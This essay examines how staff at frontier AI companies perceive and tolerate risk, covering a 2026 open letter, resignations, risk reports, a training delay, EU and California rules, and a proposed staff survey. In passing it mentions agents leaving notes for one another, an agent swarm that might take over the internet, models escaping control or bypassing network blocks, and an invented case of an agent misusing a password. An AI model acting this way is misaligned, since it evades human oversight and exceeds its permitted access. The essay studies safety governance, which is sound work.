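In July, employees of several AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI progress.

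akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The total later reached 1,386.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI could sign the letter without defying their employers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter did not ask any company to stop, so employees could sign it and keep training models. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, though they may have been avoiding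 public attention rather than their managers.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on training Anthropic's models, also signed. In a post on 8 September he resigned and urged other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that staff at OpenAI, where he had previously worked, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". In effect he accused OpenAI's staff of perceiving too little risk and Anthropic's of tolerating too much.

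Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety but feared what competition would make it do later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Anthropic did not respond as a company at first, but two of its senior researchers publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, stressing that this was a personal estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

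On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

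That seems inconsistent with Marks's remark. The employees may have had other executives in mind, or they may judge executives by their plans for the next model rather than by the odds they quote.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had already delayed training one model. Six days later, Amodei announced that delay himself.

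### How a 10% risk can go with a "low" rating

While Hubinger was warning of extinction, Anthropic's formal assessments of its current models were much less alarming. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The two statements are compatible, because Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and includes models that nobody has built yet. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. The total over ten years is:

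1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.0002) … (1 − 0.0512) ≈ 9.9%

About half of that risk falls in the tenth year, so managers could truthfully tell staff for several years running that the current models were low-risk. But staff who have heard the same sentence every year may not notice when it stops being true, so it is very important that the people who write the risk reports do.

### How accurate the formal accounts are

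METR has reviewed how Anthropic's reports treat automated research, meaning AI that speeds up AI development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

The August report was again too reassuring. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.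 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The more serious omission was the uncertainty, because the public read an upper limit where the company privately had only a best guess. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, since at either speed a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes about six months. METR's own estimate for October was also about twice the earlier pace, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. At those speeds, the same progress would take about nine months or four.

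Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Employees can see more than outsiders, but they may still misjudge how fast the models are improving. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it concerns personal productivity, not the models' rate of improvement. Still, someone who feels 12 times faster could easily come to believe that runaway progress has begun.

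A formal account can also include only the failures that someone has noticed. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic retroactively raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. An employee who trusted the official rating during that period would have underestimated the risk through no fault of their own.

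### What frank talk could do to staff

The most hopeful possibility is that frank leaders help employees form better-calibrated estimates of risk. Anthropic's staff can read about their leaders' doubts, so they don't have to guess at them as they would if managers kept those doubts hidden.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned readers not to dismiss the Hugging Face break-in just because nobody was hurt, and said that every AI company should act as if it had happened to them. He presented it as a disaster that almost happened, the more cautionary of the two framings that Tinsley and colleagues tested. He also made a forecast that people can check, saying he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

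Forecasts like that would help to test whether frank talk improves employees' calibration. It probably does if the employees who heard the most of it also best predict the next year's incidents. If their estimates just move closer to the chief executive's number, they are only repeating his view.

Hubinger's figure is not unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when asked about losing control of AI. But experts can agree and still be badly calibrated, particularly about an event that has never happened.

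Frank talk might also make a high risk seem normal. According to Fortune (2026), people more senior than Coxon had issued some version of the same warning at least four times since 2023. Axios points out that researchers inside the labs can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. A new employee who hears the figure over lunch and then watches everyone go back to work learns how colleagues respond to it. This is a descriptive norm, and it can raise risk tolerance without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

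NASA's engineers grew comfortable with foam strikes partly because shuttles kept returning safely. Anthropic's staff can't justify comfort the same way, because a year without serious incidents is very little evidence about a danger that Hubinger expects mostly from future models. If they have grown comfortable, the cause is more likely habit than a misreading of the safety record.

One sign that employees had got used to talk of high risk would be that long-serving staff quote the same odds as newcomers but object to fewer risky decisions. Coxon's resignation after three years in the industry shows that the talk had not numbed everyone. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan could have a different effect, because it conveys a great threat and very little sense that anything can be done about it. Some readers may respond by trying not to think about the subject, and an observer would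 find it hard to tell them from people who had got used to it.

A warning can directly raise risk tolerance if it comes with a reason to accept the danger. Amodei begins his September essay with what AI could do for medicine, and mentions that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. An employee moved by this could finish the essay believing the risk is higher than they had thought, but also more willing to accept it.

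### A delay of six weeks, or of two to three days

By Zohar's reasoning, staff should learn more from what leaders sacrifice than from any essay, much as staff at Texas City did from the budget cut. Anthropic's clearest recent sacrifice was the one described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

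However, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, forecasts that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei also announced a less eye-catching measure that could have a larger effect. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Using a model from the same group, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers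 would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

The delay's effect on staff depends more on how much the company gave up than on how much safer the delay makes the world, which is what critics are asking about. Even if a large sacrifice achieved almost nothing, employees would still learn from it that safety sometimes takes priority over the schedule. By this standard, they should learn more from the delay than from OpenAI's summer pause, which followed a rule OpenAI had already written down. Amodei reports no such rule behind his decision, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails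 in new essay*, notes that he announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

It is less clear whether the delay really was expensive. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The public can't tell, but many employees can, because they know what the computers were doing in December. If the delay was mostly for show, staff would be the first to notice, and it could leave them more cynical than if Anthropic had announced nothing.

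Even a genuine delay might make some employees less careful. Those who believe that six weeks of work fixed the security problem will perceive less risk, whether or not the work succeeded.

What happens in January will be better evidence than the announcement. Anthropic says it will postpone the training further if necessary. If it does so because the new standard has not been met, and other teams then hold back their own projects over similar doubts, the delay will probably have lowered the risk that people there accept. If training starts on time with the work unfinished, staff will learn that meeting the date mattered more than meeting the standard.

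### If we stop, someone worse will do it

Many people at these companies think the risk is high and that quitting would make it higher. Marks lists fear of "less responsible" competitors among the reasons companies keep building.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates the argument with an 80% chance that things go right if the careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the careful company has an even chance of building it first, the overall risk of disaster is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%. If it drops out, the risk is 40%. Amodei would add that rivals copy good practices, because safety helps to attract staff and customers. If copying cut the rival's risk from 40% to 30%, the overall risk with the careful company still in the race would be 25%.

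An employee who accepts these numbers need not be reckless. They may hate a 25% risk, but none of their options makes it smaller, and leaving would raise it by 15 percentage points. Asking how much risk they would tolerate misses their reason for staying, which is to keep the risk lower than it would be if they left.

The argument's weak spot is its assumption that the race would go on at the same speed without the careful company. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In the example, the careful company does harm by taking part if the extra competition adds more than 15 points to the danger regardless of who wins. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top on safety, and that even the top of the safety race is woefully inadequate.

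Foreign rivals also depend on American companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

Pausing is another alternative to racing, besides dropping out. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

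The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but nobody has measured them, and the people who estimate them have incomes that depend on one of the answers. Every company can also believe it is the careful one. Coxon thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

At most, the argument justifies working for the careful company, but not any particular shortcut there. A company that skips a safety check to stay ahead gives up some of the care that was its reason for competing, so staff who use the argument to defend a badly monitored test have misunderstood it.

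### Who joins, who leaves and who speaks

Anthropic's staff may have been worried before any of its leaders spoke to them. Amodei writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in. Either way, a survey that found more concern at Anthropic than at Google could reflect whom each company attracts rather than what it tells them. Anthropic's larger number of signatures could have the same explanation.

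Resignations can also raise employees' average risk tolerance without changing anyone's own limit. In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, 20 will accept a risk of up to 8% and the other 80 up to 20%, so the average limit is 17.6%. A frank talk from the chief executive then convinces everyone that the risk is 10%, and the 20 more cautious employees resign, which raises the average limit to 20%. A researcher who surveyed the company before the talk and after the resignations would find that risk tolerance had risen, and might wrongly conclude that the talk had made danger seem normal.

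Money may affect both how much risk employees perceive and how much they accept. Employees with shares gain if the company grows quickly, which makes the goal more valuable to them and may make them more receptive to reassuring evidence. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by resigning two months before they would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI. Money also makes frank statements harder to interpret. Some people thought Hubinger's post was marketing ahead of the stock market listing and others thought it was a blunder, although prominent researchers had been giving similar odds for years.

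None of the public evidence shows what most employees think. Employees who signed the July letter supported one request to the government, but one signer could put the risk at 1% and another at 50%. The list also leaves out everyone who disagreed, was too busy or never opened the email.

Mills's sources are fewer and less representative. They included people outside the two companies, and people who talk to reporters are probably more alarmed than their colleagues. Even 30 sources would be one for every 29 Anthropic and OpenAI employees who had signed the letter by 28 July. The sources are understandably anonymous, especially at OpenAI after the October dispute over its dismissals, but this means readers can't judge how close each of them was to the models. Two dozen people can reliably show that colleagues are arguing about whether to release a model, but not how many are on each side.

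## Rules that ask AI developers for a risk culture, and how to measure its effect

An anonymous survey could show how many employees take each side of such an argument. European rules for AI developers now list such surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture, and a California law sets out how the largest developers must handle warnings from their staff. Neither asks companies to find out how dangerous their employees think the work is or how much danger they would accept.

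### What the European code asks for

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Companies that sign promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure that the people who manage these risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure gives seven examples of what this could look like:

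- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Those who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
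- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good reason to believe.

The phrase "reasoned and balanced" suggests that the aim is for staff to be well calibrated about risk, since frightened staff could be as poorly calibrated as complacent ones. But the seven items are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could claim a healthy risk culture without surveying anyone.

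The example about leaders is also rather weak, since Zohar argues that staff learn more from what managers do than from a written framework. The example about incentives is more demanding, as is Measure 8.2, which requires a company's top management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. At Texas City, the budget convinced workers that safety came second.

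The suggested survey would measure psychological safety and knowledge of the rules. A company whose employees all felt free to speak and knew the reporting channels would get an excellent result even if they all thought the danger was trivial.

The code also covers near misses, but only indirectly. Companies have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the report should include any related patterns, such as data on near misses. The drafters explain that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and some of it may be lost before the company realises what has happened. OpenAI had this problem with the agents' message board in July. The drafters add that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a reassurance that blame-free hospitals also give their nurses.

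### Who has to follow it

Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The chapter's chairs drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

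Meta still has to obey the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. For companies that signed, the European Commission (2025) focuses on whether they keep to the code. This gives Measure 8.3 some force, although a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "promote" a culture.

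### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is narrower but binding. It gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

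| Duty | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Promote a healthy risk culture (EU code) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| No retaliation against covered employees, and clear notice of their rights (SB 53) | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| An anonymous reporting process, monthly updates to the person who reported, and a quarterly summary for officers and directors (SB 53) | Those same developers, if their yearly revenue is above $500 million |

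LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold by 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as having also passed the revenue threshold. Other developers may well have passed these thresholds since then.

The monthly update fills a gap in OpenAI's policy, which sets no response times for concerns about AI safety. The quarterly summary could help with warnings that stop partway up the management chain. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to share it with that director.

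SB 53 also makes it easier to challenge a dismissal whose motive is unclear. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge asked for a temporary order has to consider whether the dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. But outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients of protected reports, so telling METR about a danger would not in itself be protected.

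The law counts something as a catastrophe only if a single incident threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves certain kinds of danger, such as a model escaping control. Somebody at OpenAI who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May might not have thought of it in those terms. LawAI expects uncertainty about what counts to discourage people from reporting.

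LawAI also points out that the law excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, though an employee who sues could also win damages.

### How the companies score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has graded what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

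On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security. xAI also got 50%, for saying it might survey employees about their views on important future developments in AI. This seems to be the closest any of the frameworks comes to measuring what staff think about risk.

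All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company doesn't write down its tolerance, its employees have to work it out from how managers behave.

The scores depend heavily on which document a promise appears in. OpenAI received only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not include a promise to protect people from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in the policy itself, which Stelling and colleagues did not grade. They note that companies may do more or less than they write down. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual published safety information, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The Anthropic framework they graded is also out of date, since the company replaced it in February 2026.

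The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence, including news reports, past whistleblowing cases and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies filled in. Seven experts graded the companies. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four failed, including xAI, whose framework had done comparatively well on risk culture.

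The institute also scored each company's whistleblowing policy out of 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. All nine companies scored zero for tracking how well their whistleblowing systems work, such as by counting cases of retaliation and asking whistleblowers whether they were satisfied. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

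The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July or the dismissals in October.

The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. Its description of best practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. This is a useful minimum, but a company-wide average can hide a group that is afraid to raise concerns. At Texas City in 2006, the operations managers could have met a 70% standard on a similar question, but the operators could not.

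A developer can therefore get a high grade in either assessment almost regardless of what the people who run the tests think of the danger, so the only way to learn their views is to ask them.

### A survey that separates perception from tolerance

A developer could give its staff the same written scenarios and ask for two numbers about each. Here is an invented one:

> During a hacking test, an agent found a password it was not meant to have. The team has cancelled the password. If the test continues overnight, the agent may get into company systems outside the test, and cleaning up after that would take a week. Stopping now would delay the results by two days.

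Each person answers three questions:

1. In how many out of 100 tests like this would the agent get into other systems?
2. How high would that number have to be for you to stop the test?
3. Would you stop this one?

The first answer measures how likely the person thinks the harm is, with its severity fixed at a week's work. The second measures tolerance. The third checks the first two, because somebody who answers 20 and then 50 should let the test continue. If many people's third answers don't fit their first two, they may have misunderstood the questions or be thinking about something the scenario leaves out, such as whether they have the authority to stop a test.

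The researchers could also add the sentence "The model is due for release on Friday" to half of the questionnaires, chosen at random. If people who read it give the same first answer as the others but a higher second one, the deadline has raised their tolerance. If their first answer is lower, the deadline has made the risk seem smaller to them.

Suppose a company tries out a new incident notice on some teams and coaches the managers of others. The invented results might look like this:

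| Group | Typical estimate, out of 100 | Typical stopping point, out of 100 | Would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual notice | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| New notice | 30 | 20 | 65% |
| Usual notice, coached managers | 20 | 13 | 65% |

Answers to the first two questions show that the notice made people see more danger, while the coaching made them accept less of it. If the survey had included only the third question, the notice and the coaching would appear to have worked equally well.

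Whether the notice improved calibration depends on the true figure. If agents get into other systems in 30 out of 100 such tests, the notice corrected an underestimate, but if they do so in 10, it made an overestimate worse.

### Checking the estimates

For common events, a company can wait and count how often they happen. Suppose it runs 50 similar tests over the next few months and agents get into other systems in 15 of them, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so both 20% and 30% remain plausible estimates. With 60 cases in 200 tests, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%, which rules out 20%.

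Staff decisions can distort the observed rate. If people stop the tests that look most dangerous, only the safer ones finish, and the rate will be too low. The researchers therefore need some questions that will be answered whatever staff decide, such as how often a new model tries to bypass a network block in a fixed set of tests.

They should also compare each person's estimate with the outcome, because averages can mislead. If half the staff say 5, the other half say 55, and the outcome is 30, the average is exactly right even though every estimate is off by 25.

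Researchers can't count occurrences of the dangers that worry people most, such as a model permanently escaping human control. The best available option is to compare staff estimates with those of outside experts who answer before seeing what staff said. If the experts' estimates range from 1% to 50%, a researcher can report how staff compare with them but has no grounds to call an employee who says 5% badly calibrated.

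### Running the trial

To find out whether a message causes a change, the company has to decide at random who receives it. It should assign whole teams, because teammates would show each other their notices. Both versions must be true and include every instruction staff need to stay safe. They can differ in emphasis, as the two notices about the dropped pump did.

Comparing two notices would show which one works better, but not whether either is better than sending none. It would usually be wrong to keep staff uninformed just to find that out. Coaching is easier to delay, so half of the managers could have it now and the rest after the last survey. The supervisor trials described earlier used much the same method, but workers were not asked about their risk perception or tolerance.

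How many people would it take? Suppose half the staff would stop the test after the usual notice, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (called power) of detecting the difference if it is real. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84. The average of the two shares is 57.5%, so the number needed in each group is:

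(1.96 × √(2 × 0.575 × 0.425) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35))² / 0.15² ≈ 170

This assumes that everyone's answer is independent. People in the same team share a manager and talk to each other, so their answers tend to be alike, and a tenth colleague adds less information than the first. If the correlation within teams of ten is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

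Each group then needs 170 × 1.9 = 323 people. In whole teams this comes to 33 per group, or 660 people in all.

If only seven people in each team of ten reply, the factor falls to 1.6 because each team contributes fewer similar answers, and the trial needs 272 replies per group. But collecting them takes 39 teams per group, so the company has to invite 780 people in total.

The largest developers could probably manage this, given that 533 Anthropic employees had signed the July letter by the end of that month. A smaller company with 20 teams of ten could not, because its 100 people per group would provide only as much information as about 53 independent answers. Its trial could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 76%, and would probably miss a change of 15 points, which would matter a great deal.

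To get round this, several small companies could run the same trial and combine the results. A small company could also analyse the numbers people gave in the first two questions, which contain more information than a yes or no. Asking the same people before and after the notice would help too. If the two sets of answers correlate at about 0.6, the trial needs roughly a third fewer people, but the researchers must then link each person's answers, which makes anonymity harder to protect.

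To measure what employees do rather than what they say they would do, the company could plant a harmless fake warning in each team's logs, as part of an announced programme of drills, and count how many teams report it. This avoids the problem hospitals have with error reports, because the researchers know exactly how many warnings there were to find.

### Getting honest answers

Publishing survey results by team can reveal how individuals answered, even if the company withholds results for small teams. Suppose a company reports that 10 of the 25 people in a department are afraid to raise concerns. It also publishes results for two of the department's three teams, which together have 21 people, 6 of them afraid. It withholds the third team's results because that team has only four members. Anyone who sees the published results, including the third team's manager, can subtract 6 from 10 and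 learn that all four are afraid.

Background questions carry a similar risk. A team code, a job title and a year of joining can together identify somebody in a team of ten. The trial needs the team code because the analysis has to account for teammates answering alike, but it can omit most of the other background questions. Personal links in the invitation emails would also justifiably worry people.

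Even with full anonymity, some people will give the answer they think the company wants. The operators at the Malaysian refineries reported almost no tolerance for risk, and staff at an AI developer would easily guess that the company wants to hear "I would stop the test". The scenario mentions that stopping would cause a two-day delay, which makes it easier for staff to admit they would continue.

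If both groups exaggerate their caution equally, the comparison between them may still be fair. The greater danger is that staff learn the expected answers from the notice. For example, a team that has just read "always stop if in doubt" knows how to answer a question about stopping. The survey should therefore come several weeks later, leave out any mention of the notice, and use scenarios very different from the incident.

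For a very sensitive question, such as whether someone has kept quiet about a safety concern this year, each person can toss a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so nobody can tell whether a particular person who said yes has kept quiet. If 62% say yes, about 50 points come from heads. The other 12 come from the half who got tails, so about 24% of staff have kept quiet. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise, so the survey needs about five times as many people to estimate that 24% as accurately as a direct question would if everyone answered it honestly.

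Staff may doubt all these protections if their employer holds the raw answers, so an outside research group should collect them and give the company only the totals. The European Commission's chapter defines "independent external" as a person or body that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. A consultancy that hopes for another contract would struggle to meet this definition. Several developers could instead pay for the survey through a common fund, or a regulator could commission it.

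Before anyone sees a result, the company and the researchers should agree in writing on the main question, the analysis and the right to publish. They also need a way to pass on a warning of urgent danger raised in a comment box without revealing who wrote it. Given the dispute at OpenAI over what staff may tell evaluators, employees would also need written permission to take part. Invented scenarios help because employees can respond to them without disclosing anything about a real model.
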